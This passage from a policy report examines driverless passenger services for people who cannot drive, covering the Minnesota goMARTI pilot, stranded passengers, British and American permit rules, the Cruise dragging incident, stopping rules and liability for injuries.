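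The Minnesota pilot carried far more people, partly because its managers kept changing it. When older people said they could not walk a block to a stop, the managers put stops at the doors of four senior living facilities. They also moved eight other stops by a few metres to keep passengers out of snowbanks. But the vans ran for 50 hours a week, starting at 2 pm from Tuesday to Friday, and MnDOT acknowledged that this schedule did not suit most workers.

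Operators drove roughly a tenth of the miles in 2024, including turns across oncoming traffic without a green arrow, which the system could not yet make. They also loaded and secured every wheelchair. The vans had two minor collisions in 27 months. A scooter rider ran into the back of one van, and another vehicle rear-ended a second. Neither collision injured anyone or involved an error by the driving system.

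Grand Rapids also shows how many days of service a weather limit could remove. The vans' laser sensors did not work below 0°F (−18°C), so on colder days the operators drove by hand. At −22°F (−30°C) the cameras failed too, and the service closed. In 2023 it closed for 3 whole days and ran entirely by hand for 24, some of them because of technical faults in late spring, and it was partly closed or partly manual on another 79. A driverless service with the same equipment would have lost at least 27 days, and some part of up to 79 more. In 2024 it would have lost at least 12. A driverless van would be least likely to come on the days when Myrna Peterson, a regular passenger aged 76, most needs one. She told Perkins (2025) that she covers about 1,600 miles a year in her wheelchair, often in rain or snow.

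The service was still growing in late 2025, when local radio station KAXE (2025) reported more than 150 stops, including some on the Leech Lake reservation. The Star Tribune has since reported a total of more than 33,000 rides. The State of Minnesota's service directory still lists an operator on board at all times.

MnDOT expected about $12 million in funding for the three years after the pilot, or $4 million a year. At 2024 ridership, that would be about $346 per passenger. The money also pays for research and a larger service, but ridership would have to grow elevenfold to bring the figure down to the $31 that Boston's transit agency paid for a paratransit trip. MnDOT concluded that the on-demand transport, rather than the automation, was the most successful part of the project. The pilot is therefore good evidence that people in a small town will use free door-to-door vans, but weak evidence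 for automating them.

### When a vehicle stops with a passenger who cannot leave

A safe stop may still leave the passenger stranded. Detroit's shuttle was in little danger of a crash while it waited behind a parked car, but without an operator, a passenger in a wheelchair might have had to wait until the car's owner came back.

The operator should choose stopping places before the service opens, so that the vehicle can usually reach one. A good stopping place is out of traffic, with level ground for a ramp and a reliable phone signal. The operating domain should exclude roads with no signal, because staff could not speak to the passenger or find out what was wrong.

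Once the vehicle has stopped, remote staff should contact the passenger immediately and try to get the vehicle moving. Zhong and colleagues suggest letting staff drive stopped vehicles remotely, but warn that even a half-second delay in the connection could cause a crash. A vehicle travels 2.5 metres in half a second at 18 km/h, and 5.6 metres at 40 km/h. Remote driving is therefore more plausible for moving slowly around a parked car than for finishing a journey.

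If the vehicle cannot continue within a few minutes, the operator has to send a replacement that suits the passenger. For a wheelchair user, that means a van with a ramp and a trained driver. Somebody should go to a passenger with dementia even if the fault looks easy to fix. If there is smoke, floodwater or a medical emergency, staff should call the emergency services first.

A maximum waiting time also limits the service area. If *T* is the longest acceptable wait, *t* is the time staff take to decide and *v* is the rescue van's average speed, the van can be no more than *v* × (*T* − *t*) away by road. With a 20-minute limit, 5 minutes to decide and a speed of 20 mph, that is 5 miles. Twenty minutes seems reasonable in a vehicle with working heating. In severe cold without heating, the limit might have to be 10 minutes, which would reduce the distance to 1.7 miles. A van parked halfway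 along a fixed hospital route could still reach all of it, but a city-wide service would need several vans or a smaller winter area.

The operator also has to plan for many vehicles stopping at the same time. If a network fault stranded ten passengers and each of two rescue vans needed half an hour per passenger, collecting everyone would take two and a half hours. The operator should never have more passengers on the road who cannot leave without help than it could reach in time, counting any taxis it has under contract.

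Passengers can also be stranded at their destination if the service shuts down before they return. A fair-weather shuttle might take a patient to hospital in the morning, then stop running when it rains in the afternoon. MnDOT had a procedure for closing in bad weather without leaving anyone behind. A driverless service should guarantee the return trip, by taxi if necessary, before it accepts the outward one.

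### How much a record elsewhere proves

Insurers must set a price for a driverless fleet entering a new city before it has had any crashes there, so they have to decide how far its good safety record elsewhere applies there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 crashes involving Waymo's cars in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, including trivial crashes and ones that other drivers caused. Jang used Waymo's published totals to estimate the mileage at about 116 million miles.

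Insurers commonly estimate a city's crash rate as a weighted average:

estimated rate = Z × (the city's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (the average for all the cities)

Each city's estimated crash rate is a weighted average of its own rate and the overall average. The weight on its own rate, Z, is *m*/(*m* + *K*), where *m* is the number of miles driven in that city. *K* is large if rates fluctuate a lot within each city, and small if the cities really differ from one another. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the average of 5.59, but only 7.3 million miles. Its Z was therefore 0.115, and its estimated rate was 6.1. Phoenix had 2.90 crashes per million miles over 46.6 million miles, so its Z was 0.455 and its estimated rate was 4.4.

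Those weights imply that *K* is about 56 million miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving 100 miles a day covers 3.65 million miles in its first year, so its own record would get a weight of about 6%, and the rest of the estimate would come from elsewhere. *K* is a rough figure because it is based on only four cities, but halving it would raise the weight to only about 12%.

Such heavy borrowing is risky when places differ. When Jang predicted each city's crashes from the other three, a model that treated all miles alike did much worse than models that allowed cities to differ. Jang also measured how similar the cities were in their roads, land use, pedestrians and human crashes, finding, for example, that Boston resembled San Francisco and Denver resembled Austin and Phoenix. But using these similarities did not clearly improve the predictions, and simulations suggested that it would take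 about twelve cities to show whether they helped.

All these miles came from one company's cars, and nearly all of them from one version of its software. A hospital shuttle with another maker's software, a different body and a top speed of 18 km/h differs from a Waymo in Phoenix much more than Boston differs from San Francisco.

Evidence may not even carry over from autumn to winter in the same town. The vans in Grand Rapids had been running since October 2022, but in January 2023 the automated system did only 30.5% of the driving. In January 2024 it did 90.3%. Fewer snowy days explain part of the gain, but the share also rose from 69.5% in March 2023 to 88.9% in December 2023, and those months had almost the same number of snowy days. Experience with local winters had evidently improved the service in ways that summer driving could not have. The share of automated driving shows where the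 system still needs help, though it does not measure how often the vans crash.

### How slowly a small fleet gathers evidence

According to the earlier calculations, automated vehicles would need to drive about 2 million miles without an injury crash, or 136 million without a fatal one, to show a better record than human drivers. The table shows how long different fleets would take to drive these distances.

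| Fleet | Miles a year | Years to 2 million miles | Years to 136 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacksonville's shuttles | 61,000 | 33 | 2,230 |
| 100 vans at goMARTI's average of 56 miles a day | 2.04 million | 1.0 | 67 |
| 100 vehicles at 100 miles a day | 3.65 million | 0.5 | 37 |
| The same 100 vehicles, counting only snowy miles (a tenth of the total) | 365,000 | 5.5 | 373 |

The first row covers the automated shuttle service in Jacksonville, Florida, which carried 15,200 passengers in its first year. Metro Magazine's *Florida's JTA Marks One Year NAVI Anniversary* (2026) reported that the driving system caused no safety incidents. This is encouraging but weak evidence of safety, because human drivers, who have 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, would have had a 91% chance of covering the same distance without one.

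Restricting the service slows the collection of safety evidence. The vehicles drive fewer miles, and human drivers also have fewer injury crashes on slow, quiet roads, so it takes more miles to show that the vehicles are safer. If the human rate on the hospital route were half the urban average, the shuttle would need 4 million miles instead of 2 million. At 64 miles a day, five days a week, one shuttle would take about 240 years to drive that far.

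A small service therefore has to decide whether to expand before it has an adequate crash record of its own, using more frequent events such as hard braking and operators taking over. The manufacturer in the Detroit service refused to release its operating data, so outsiders cannot know how often either happened in 13 weeks of driving.

### Who may book

Suppose a service can give 20 rides an hour, and in its busiest hour it receives 30 requests, 12 of them from non-drivers. If it chose riders at random, it would carry about 8 of the 12. If it gave non-drivers priority, it would carry all 12 and 8 other people. If it accepted only non-drivers, it would carry the same 12 and leave 8 rides unused. Accepting only non-drivers therefore helps them no more than priority does in this hour, but it reduces the miles driven by an unproven vehicle.

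The exclusive rule also turns away some people it ought to help. A man of 80 with failing sight may still hold a licence and drive to the shops. If he must give up the licence before he can book, he cannot first find out whether he could manage without his car. A priority service could let him try the service while he still has his licence. An exclusive service could also admit people who are thinking of giving up driving, but that rule would be harder to check. Either way, the operator needs only a yes or no from a doctor or transit agency, not the diagnosis.

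Minnesota's experience suggests that a service's design can matter as much as its eligibility rule. Anyone could ride, but the vans were free, some had ramps, and a local call centre took bookings from people without smartphones. The Grand Rapids Herald Review's *GoMARTI expanding into Cohasset* (2024) reports that by May 2024 the service had carried 9,710 passengers and provided more than 800 wheelchair rides, or roughly one for every twelve passengers. Many of the other passengers were probably non-drivers too, since MnDOT describes the core group as people who rode nearly every day and often had no other transport.

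A backup rule needs a precise trigger, such as a paratransit van that is 30 minutes late, and a substitute for when bad weather stops the automated vehicles too. Human-driven vehicles can be that substitute. goMARTI added three of them when its service area grew in 2025 (KAXE, 2025). A dispatcher with both kinds could send an automated vehicle when the route, the weather and the passenger's needs were all within its limits, and a human-driven one otherwise. The operator could then set strict limits on the automated vehicles without refusing anyone a trip. This would save less on drivers' wages, but the added expense is justified in a service for people who cannot drive, until the automated vehicles can handle more of the trips.

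## Permits, monitoring and the power to stop a service

An operator that sets its own limits on routes, hours and weather can loosen them when it wants more customers. Somebody outside the company therefore has to approve the limits, check how the service performs and stop it if necessary.

### Approving a vehicle together with its setting

Regulators usually test vehicles under fixed conditions, for example by measuring a car's braking distance from a set speed. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that such tests cannot show whether an automated vehicle is safe. With ordinary cruise control, the driver judges whether the road is suitable, but an automated vehicle has to make that judgement itself, and nobody can list every situation it will meet. London and Danks propose a regulator modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines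 in stages.

The regulator would approve what London and Danks call an "ensemble", meaning the hardware and software together with the conditions in which the developer expects them to work. Their example is a delivery truck that runs between an airport and a few depots. If the truck started delivering throughout a city, it would need a new approval, because it would meet situations that nobody tested on the depot routes. The hospital shuttle in the last section would likewise need a new approval before it added a stop at a supermarket. London and Danks do not count passengers as part of the ensemble, but a regulator of services for non-drivers should, because a van that carries blind passengers well may be unable to secure a powered wheelchair.

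Engineers do early testing in simulation and on closed tracks, varying the conditions to find out where the vehicle fails. They use the results to define where it may run. For the shuttle, they might try parked cars, steam and a lost positioning signal, all of which caused trouble in Detroit.

In transitional testing, the vehicle moves onto public roads under close supervision, starting in easy conditions and adding harder ones. The developer has to seek out particular situations instead of just accumulating miles. London and Danks say that a regulator would learn fairly little from two million miles without an accident unless it also knew where the vehicle had driven them.

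In confirmatory testing, the vehicle does its intended job in uncontrolled conditions for long enough to measure its reliability. Trained engineers supervise at first and log every intervention. If a fault leads to a design change, the vehicle may have to repeat some earlier tests.

After approval, the regulator would keep monitoring the vehicle in everyday use. It could demand any data about the vehicle's design and performance, order changes and restrict where the vehicle runs. London and Danks accept that this would slow development, and that companies would have a stronger motive for fighting such a regulator than the public would have for campaigning for one.

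The comparison with medicines fails most clearly on consent, because other road users have no chance to give it. London and Danks reply that the regulator could step in on the public's behalf, but this is a reasonable substitute only if the regulator promptly finds out what has gone wrong. A pill also keeps the same formula after approval, while a company can change the software in its whole fleet overnight, so a bad update could make every vehicle dangerous at once.

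### Britain's pilot permits

Britain has adopted much of this approach. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a permit for an automated passenger service must specify the area, the vehicles, the period and any conditions. Conditions can limit the service further, so the government could presumably restrict a service to daylight or to registered non-drivers. The roads minister laid the detailed regulations before Parliament on 23 April 2026, according to Lightwood's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). Applications opened on 22 May, as the government announced in *Passengers one step closer to booking taxi and bus-style self-driving vehicles* (2026).

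*Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guidance for local authorities, explains how two national agencies share the work. The Vehicle Certification Agency decides whether the vehicle can drive itself safely, and in what operating domain. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) decides whether the company can run a passenger service, then monitors it.

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) requires the vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inspectors audit the company, review its safety evidence and run spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The company must give notice before making certain changes to hardware or software, and the agency decides case by case which changes require notice. London and Danks propose that the regulator reassess the vehicle after every change, which is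 safer in principle but hard to manage when software changes often.

Local authorities can veto a service. One that resembles a taxi needs the consent of every taxi licensing authority in its area, and one that resembles a bus needs the consent of the body that controls bus franchises, where there is one. Each authority has six weeks to answer yes or no. If it does not reply, or refuses without giving written reasons, it counts as having consented. A small council with no transport specialists could therefore consent by missing the deadline. An authority that wants changes, such as more vehicles with ramps, has to negotiate them before the six weeks begin.

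Permits can last up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) explains that the shorter period is government policy and is not in the regulations. Of the 137 people and organisations who answered a question about it, 86 supported starting with shorter permits.

A short permit leaves little time to gather evidence. Operators must apply for renewal two to six months before the permit expires, so the holder of a 12-month permit has to apply by the end of month ten. By then, the twenty-car service from the earlier examples would have driven about 608,000 miles. A fleet with the same injury crash rate as human drivers would have a 40% chance of driving that far without an injury crash, so a record of no injury crashes would not show that the cars were safer than human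 drivers.

DVSA can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit if, for example, the operator breaches a condition, the vehicles repeatedly break traffic law or delay an ambulance, or there are serious safety concerns. In urgent cases it can suspend the service before hearing the operator's side. It can also act if something the operator predicted in its application did not happen. Authorities that care about access should therefore ask applicants to commit to figures, such as how many vehicles will have ramps and how long wheelchair users will wait.

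DVSA cannot impose fines until the rest of the Act takes effect, which the government plans for the second half of 2027. Until then, it can formally penalise poor service only by changing or removing the permit. That is a clumsy way to deal with an operator that often keeps wheelchair users waiting, because suspending the permit would leave those users with no ride.

Local authorities cannot suspend a permit themselves. One council told the Department for Transport that it might need to stop a service immediately in a case the minister did not consider urgent. The department kept the power to suspend permits with the national government.

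In early September 2026, Popa reported that no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the driverless permit process. The trade association techUK (2026) had said in July that pilot applications were under consideration. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that no fully driverless passenger service had launched anywhere in Europe, and that TfL had not published its guidance on when it would consent. Wayve's supervised cars run under a separate approval. The London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026) describes it as a one-year trial.

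### Learning to serve older and disabled passengers

When deciding whether to grant a permit under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must "have regard to" how far the service is likely to improve understanding of how to design and provide such services for older or disabled passengers (section 87(3)). This gives a limited service an unusual advantage.

Suppose one company applies to run 100 cars without ramps, like those already on trial, and another applies to run five vans with attendants between sheltered housing and a hospital. The government would probably learn much more from the second about boarding, wheelchair restraints and passengers with dementia, so section 87(3) counts in its favour. That advantage would shrink with each similar service, because the government would learn little from a tenth identical hospital shuttle.

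The government must consider this factor, but it could still approve the 100 cars and reject the vans, for instance because the second company was short of money. The section also rewards companies for learning about disabled passengers, whether or not they go on to carry them. A company could learn a lot from a small trial with 20 wheelchair users and then run a large fleet that none of them could board. The section does not relax the safety requirement, which applies to the vehicle whoever rides in it.

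Every permit must also require the operator to publish reports on what it does to meet older and disabled passengers' needs and to protect passengers generally. The Department for Transport expects the reports to include the number of vehicles, miles and journeys, and it has suggested adding safety incidents and complaints. Respondents to its consultation asked for more useful figures, such as waiting times, the number of journeys by disabled passengers and how often automatic ramps work. A report that described staff training but omitted ramp failures would be of little use to a wheelchair user.

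A ten-member panel advises on accessibility, including what operators should report. Its members include Severs, who proposed the street call points for booking a ride, and researchers and consultants on disability and transport. According to the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, the government unit that runs it, the panel aims to meet every six to eight weeks, has no formal role in granting permits and cannot bind the minister. It would meet about six to nine times during a 12-month permit, which is enough to improve the guidance, but it could not stop a permit even if its own members were unable to use the vehicles.

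### American permits and crash reports

The United States has no national permit for carrying passengers in automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it later finds a safety defect.

Since 2021, NHTSA has also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In June 2025 it extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five, and excused companies from reporting minor crashes with less than $1,000 of property damage. The Insurance Institute has complained that the order still does not require companies to report mileage. The order does not cover strandings or refused rides either, so if a wheelchair user spent two hours in a stopped car, the incident would not appear in the federal crash data.

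States decide whether a driverless service may operate, and their rules vary widely. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use. The state's utilities commission regulates passenger services and publishes data on their trips. Arizona mainly asks companies to certify that they meet its requirements. Texas long had no special permit, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring driverless operators to get state authorisation.

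The British motorcycle industry association MCIA cites a Californian proposal that would require 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company could apply to test without one, and another 50,000 driverless miles before it could apply for commercial use. Twenty cars could finish each stage in 25 days. Even the dangerous vehicle in the earlier example, with nearly five times the human rate of injury crashes, would have a 70% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The distance is long enough to expose frequent faults such as hard braking or getting stuck, but too short to provide much evidence about injuries.

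The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill before the House of Representatives early that year, proposed that manufacturers prepare a documented safety case for their driving systems. It also proposed to let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, instead of 2,500, and to limit states' power to regulate how the systems perform. A safety case would bring American practice closer to Britain's. Limiting the states' power would be risky, however, because it was a state that stopped Cruise.

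### What Cruise left out

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began pulling over to reach a safe stop. It dragged her about 20 feet, at up to about 7 mph, before stopping again, which caused some of her injuries.

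Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, the staff tried to show a full video, but a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although more than 100 employees already knew about it. California's motor vehicle department said the video it saw ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging.

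The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the danger to the public and the misrepresentation. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later, then recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a crash. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had filed a false report.

The state's power to suspend was strong enough, but the department took 22 days to use it, partly because it depended on Cruise's account of the crash. A shorter reporting deadline alone would not have helped, since Cruise met officials within a day. Operators should have to hand over the complete video and vehicle logs so that officials can check the operator's account.

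The Department for Transport asks operators in the British pilot for a first report on critical incidents within 24 hours and expects them to provide all relevant data. The pilot's specific ground for acting on a false statement covers only statements made during the application. A misleading crash report would therefore have to be treated as a breach of a permit condition, so each permit should state that leaving out a material fact is a breach.

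### Overseeing remote assistance

Regulators also need to know how much a service relies on staff outside the vehicle. In the British pilot, remote staff may advise the driving system but not drive. The operator has to test the connection's delay and coverage, show what happens if it fails and manage staff fatigue. Remote staff who never meet passengers may need only a basic criminal record check, which the government justifies partly by saying that operators can record their conversations.

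These rules do not set a minimum number of staff. At Waymo's rate in California, a service with twenty cars and 200 rides a day would have about eight remote assistance stops a day, which one person could easily handle. But a power cut could stop all twenty cars at once. If each call took two minutes and no passenger could wait more than five minutes for a reply, one person could answer only three cars in time, so the service would need seven people on call.

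During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at traffic lights that had gone dark. Waymo said the surge in requests caused a backlog, and some of its cars blocked traffic while they waited.

A regulator should limit how long staff take to answer a car's request for help, and treat the number of requests as a warning sign. Punishing operators for every request would give them a reason to programme their cars to ask less often, even when the cars need help.

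### What to measure

Operators and regulators should agree on measures and thresholds before the first ride. After a bad incident, an operator has an incentive to argue that it was exceptional, while a regulator under pressure from the press may overreact. The thresholds below are examples for a service with 20 cars and 200 rides a day. Riders, local disabled people and other road users should help choose the actual thresholds.

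| Measure | What to count | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | Crashes that injure anyone, inside or outside the car | One in the first four months, or two within a year | Pause driverless rides |
| Strandings | Passengers who wait over 20 minutes for help after the car stops | The test described below | Pause driverless rides |
| Refused rides | Wheelchair users' requests that do not lead to a ride | 17 in a month | Add human-driven vehicles and investigate |
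| Waits | Pickups more than 15 minutes late | 10% in a month | Stop registering new riders |
| Remote assistance | Calls that staff take over 30 seconds to answer | 5% in a week | Run fewer cars per staff member |

Strandings need their own measure because the British guidance on reporting incidents does not list a long wait in a stopped vehicle, although operators must report journeys they fail to complete. Operators must report a collision within 24 hours, but the guidance classes a vehicle's failure to reach a safe stop as non-critical, to be reported "without unreasonable delay".

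For refused rides, suppose one request in twelve comes from a wheelchair user, as in Grand Rapids, or about 500 a month. If the operator is allowed to fail 2% of these requests, an operator just meeting that standard would average 10 failures a month. If 17 or more failures in a month counted as a breach, that operator would be in breach in about 3% of months, and one failing 5% of requests would be in breach in about 96%. The count must include requests that the app rejects automatically. It will still miss people who have given up asking, so the operator should also phone registered riders who stop booking.

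Falls while boarding and injuries from hard braking should be counted separately. At first there will be too few to set a reliable threshold, and each one should be investigated.

### A stopping rule for strandings

Suppose riders would accept one stranding per 10,000 rides but not five. A person taking two rides a day would then expect to be stranded about once every 14 years at the first rate and once in under three years at the second.

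The simplest rule would be to pause the service after five strandings in three months (18,000 rides). An operator at the acceptable rate would have about a 4% chance of triggering a pause in any one quarter, and a 14% chance of triggering at least one in a year. An operator at the unacceptable rate might also run for weeks before reaching five strandings.

A sequential test, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, allows the operator to check after every ride without raising the risk of a false alarm in this way. After *n* rides and *k* strandings, it calculates

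L = k × ln(0.0005 ÷ 0.0001) − n × (0.0005 − 0.0001)

or about 1.61*k* − 0.0004*n*. Each stranding raises L, and each ride without one lowers it slightly. The service pauses if L reaches ln 19, or about 2.94, and passes if L falls to −2.94. In practice, staff could use a table.

| Strandings so far | Pause if the latest came within | Pass after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 7,400 rides |
| 1 | – | 11,400 rides |
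| 2 | 700 rides | 15,400 rides |
| 3 | 4,700 rides | 19,400 rides |
| 4 | 8,700 rides | 23,500 rides |

A service with no strandings would pass after 37 days. A service at the acceptable rate would have about a 3% chance of being paused wrongly, and one at the unacceptable rate would have about a 5% chance of passing wrongly. The unacceptable service would pause after about 40 days on average, after stranding about four people. The count should restart whenever a service passes, because new software or winter weather could change the rate. Each new round would also carry a risk of a wrongful pause.

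The test assumes that strandings happen independently, but a network fault can cause ten at once. Staff should count such a fault as one event in the test. Under a separate rule, if a single fault strands more people than the rescue vans can reach in 20 minutes, the service should pause until the operator has fixed the fault or hired more vans.

### Pausing after an injury, and what riders lose

Pausing a service also does harm, which a stopping rule should take into account. At $15 a trip, 200 trips a day are worth $3,000 to riders. The twenty cars drive 2,000 miles a day, so the expected crash harm is $4,000 a day if the vehicle is the dangerous one from the earlier example, which costs $2.00 a mile in crashes, and $200 if it is the safe one, which costs $0.10. Leaving running costs aside, if *p* is the probability that the vehicle is dangerous, pausing is better when

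4,000p + 200(1 − p) > 3,000

which means when *p* is above 74%.

In that example, experts thought there was a 20% chance that the vehicle was dangerous, with 20 times as many injury crashes per mile as a safe one. An injury crash on the first day would raise that probability to 83%. Each day without an injury crash is evidence that the vehicle is safe, so a first one after 43 days would raise the probability only to 74%. Judged on net benefit alone, the service should pause if its first injury crash comes within about six weeks, and otherwise continue.

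That is too lenient, because much of the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the rides. If the regulator paused the service whenever the vehicle was more likely than not to be dangerous, a first crash within about four months would trigger a pause. The dangerous vehicle would have an 82% chance of crashing by then, and the safe one an 8% chance. Other drivers would be at fault in some of those crashes, so the pause should begin an investigation that could end within days.

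The stricter rule is much easier to justify if riders can still travel during the pause. Eiheiji's five-month stoppage probably only disappointed the tourists who rode its carts. Over the same period, a patient who needs dialysis three times a week would have to find about 130 other rides to and from treatment.

The British pilot requires a contingency plan for when a service cannot run, but the Department for Transport does not specify what the operator must offer instead. A permit could require the operator to set aside money for replacement rides. At $30 per taxi ride, replacing 200 rides a day for 30 days would cost $180,000, or about $2.50 for each ride the service provides in a year. Rides for passengers who need a ramp or an attendant would cost more, and the operator would have to reserve suitable vehicles before the service opened.

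A regulator can also stop part of a service. A British bus operator suggested varying the permit when a problem affects only part of the service, so that the rest can continue. If the hospital shuttle had trouble only at its new supermarket stop, DVSA could remove that stop and leave the hospital route running. A fault in the braking software would require pausing the whole service.

No permit can force a company to keep running a service that loses money. General Motors ended Cruise's taxi business for commercial reasons, more than a year after California suspended it. A transit agency that pays for automated rides should therefore have a contract that requires several months' notice before the service closes. It should also keep enough paratransit vans and drivers to carry those riders if the service ends, even though this reduces the expected savings from automation.

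## Who answers for injuries and for rides refused

Suspending a permit protects future passengers, but it does not compensate people already injured or provide rides to those the service has refused. Injured people can turn to insurers and the courts, which still rely largely on rules made for human drivers, but people whom a service cannot carry often have nobody to hold responsible.

### Why the passenger is not the driver

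Legislators wrote most traffic law on the assumption that somebody inside a moving car is driving it. California's 2012 law on automated vehicles, for example, defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat was empty, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". A blind woman who presses the start button in a driverless taxi arguably fits that definition. She would then be driving without a licence on every trip, and if the car hit a cyclist, the cyclist could try to sue her.

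Punishing a passenger who can neither see the road nor steer would be unfair. It would not make anyone safer either, because it would give the developer no reason to improve the software.

A 2017 Texas law made the owner of the driving system the operator for the purposes of traffic law, and treated the system as licensed. Florida's 2019 law made the system the operator while it is switched on and removed the requirement for a licensed human. Under laws like these, it does not matter whether the only person on board is blind, has epilepsy or has never held a licence.

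Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates two kinds of journey. In the first, a "user-in-charge" sits within reach of the controls. This person must be licensed and fit to drive, and must take over when the system signals them to, but commits no offence if the system drives badly. In the second, a licensed company oversees the journey and everybody on board is a passenger. A blind person travelling alone can make only the second kind of journey.

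Passengers can still be partly to blame for their own injuries. British courts usually cut damages by 25% if a passenger was not wearing a seat belt and one would have prevented the injury. That would be harsh on someone who cannot fasten a belt without help, so an assistive service's contract should make the service responsible for fastening it.

### One injury, five possible defendants

Suppose a transit agency pays a company to run an automated van to a hospital. The van mistakes steam for an obstacle, as Detroit's shuttle did, and brakes hard. A man's powered wheelchair tips over and he breaks his hip.

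| Possible defendant | What he might have to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the driving system | The software was defective, or the company tested it carelessly | The company holds the evidence |
| Maker of the vehicle or tiedown | An anchor or strap was too weak | The maker may blame whoever fastened it |
| Fleet operator | Staff did not secure the chair or maintain the van | The operator may say that he secured it himself |
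| Remote staff | A helper sent the van off before he was ready | The helper has little money, so he would really be suing the employer |
| Transit agency | It hired a company that it should have known was unsuitable | The law may cap what he can recover |

Waymo both develops the driving system and runs the fleet, so there is one less dispute over who is responsible. A small service is more likely to involve several companies that can blame one another. The transit agency should therefore require one of them to pay passengers' claims in full and then recover the other companies' shares from them.

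Nevada caps most injury awards against public bodies at $200,000, but a driverless taxi company there must carry at least $1.5 million of insurance for each crash, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 706B* (2026). The $1.5 million has to cover everyone hurt and all damaged property, and lifetime care for one severe spinal injury can cost more than that.

The $1.5 million minimum applies only while the company is providing "transportation services", which begin when it accepts a booking and end when every passenger has got out. The minimum therefore applies to a car on its way to collect a passenger, but not to one that hits a pedestrian while waiting for a booking. Other insurance requirements may apply in that case, but a pedestrian's protection should not depend on whether the car has a booking.

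### Fault, defects and Britain's insurer-first rule

In a negligence claim, the man has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Many American states hold taxi and bus companies to a higher standard towards their passengers, which would help him but not a cyclist outside the van.

In a product liability claim, he has to prove that the product was defective, but not always that anyone was careless. If he claims the design was defective, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. His lawyer might argue that the van should brake more gently when it is unsure what lies ahead. The developer could reply that gentler braking would keep a wheelchair upright but might kill a child hidden by the steam.

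Settling such an argument requires expensive experts. Suppose their fees come to $150,000 and he has a 60% chance of winning. If the injury is worth $400,000 in damages, he would gain $90,000 on average by suing (0.6 × 400,000 − 150,000). For a broken wrist worth $40,000, he would lose $126,000 on average, so he would probably get nothing unless the company chose to settle.

A new European Union directive makes this easier for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and courts may presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

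Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people who are hurt, including passengers. They do not have to show that anyone was careless or that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the developer, the vehicle maker or anyone else responsible. The insurer is much better able than an injured passenger to pay for experts and demand the vehicle's logs.

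The insurer-first rule suits people who cannot drive, but it leaves gaps. A woman who falls from a ramp while the van is parked may not be able to show that the vehicle was "driving itself". A limited service could close this gap by contract, with the operator's insurer agreeing to pay for any injury from the start of boarding until the passenger is safely on the pavement. Under the rule, a patient who misses dialysis because the van never came also receives nothing. The rule covers only vehicles that the government has officially recognised as self-driving, so a local authority should confirm that a pilot vehicle qualifies before consenting to it.

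### How the supervisor took the blame in Arizona

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. Police said a television programme was streaming on her phone. The NTSB found that she had spent much of the trip looking away from the road, and gave this as the probable cause of the crash.

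The NTSB also found serious failures by Uber. The company had recently cut the staff in each test car from two to one, did little to check whether supervisors were paying attention, and had no adequate plan for the boredom of watching a system that usually works. Its software was designed to wait one second before responding to an emergency, in case of a false alarm. When that second ended, the car was a fifth of a second from hitting Herzberg.

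Uber settled with members of her family within two weeks. In 2019 a prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez failed at her job, so it was not wrong to hold her responsible. But Uber chose the software, the staffing and the working conditions, and could have changed any of them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the operator absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

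The attendants and remote helpers in a limited service could end up in the same position. An attendant fastening a wheelchair cannot also watch the road, and a helper answering calls from twenty cars cannot watch them all. The permit should name the company responsible for the driving and state that attendants and remote helpers are not supervising it. If the operator needs someone to supervise the driving, that person should have no other duties.

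### What disability law requires

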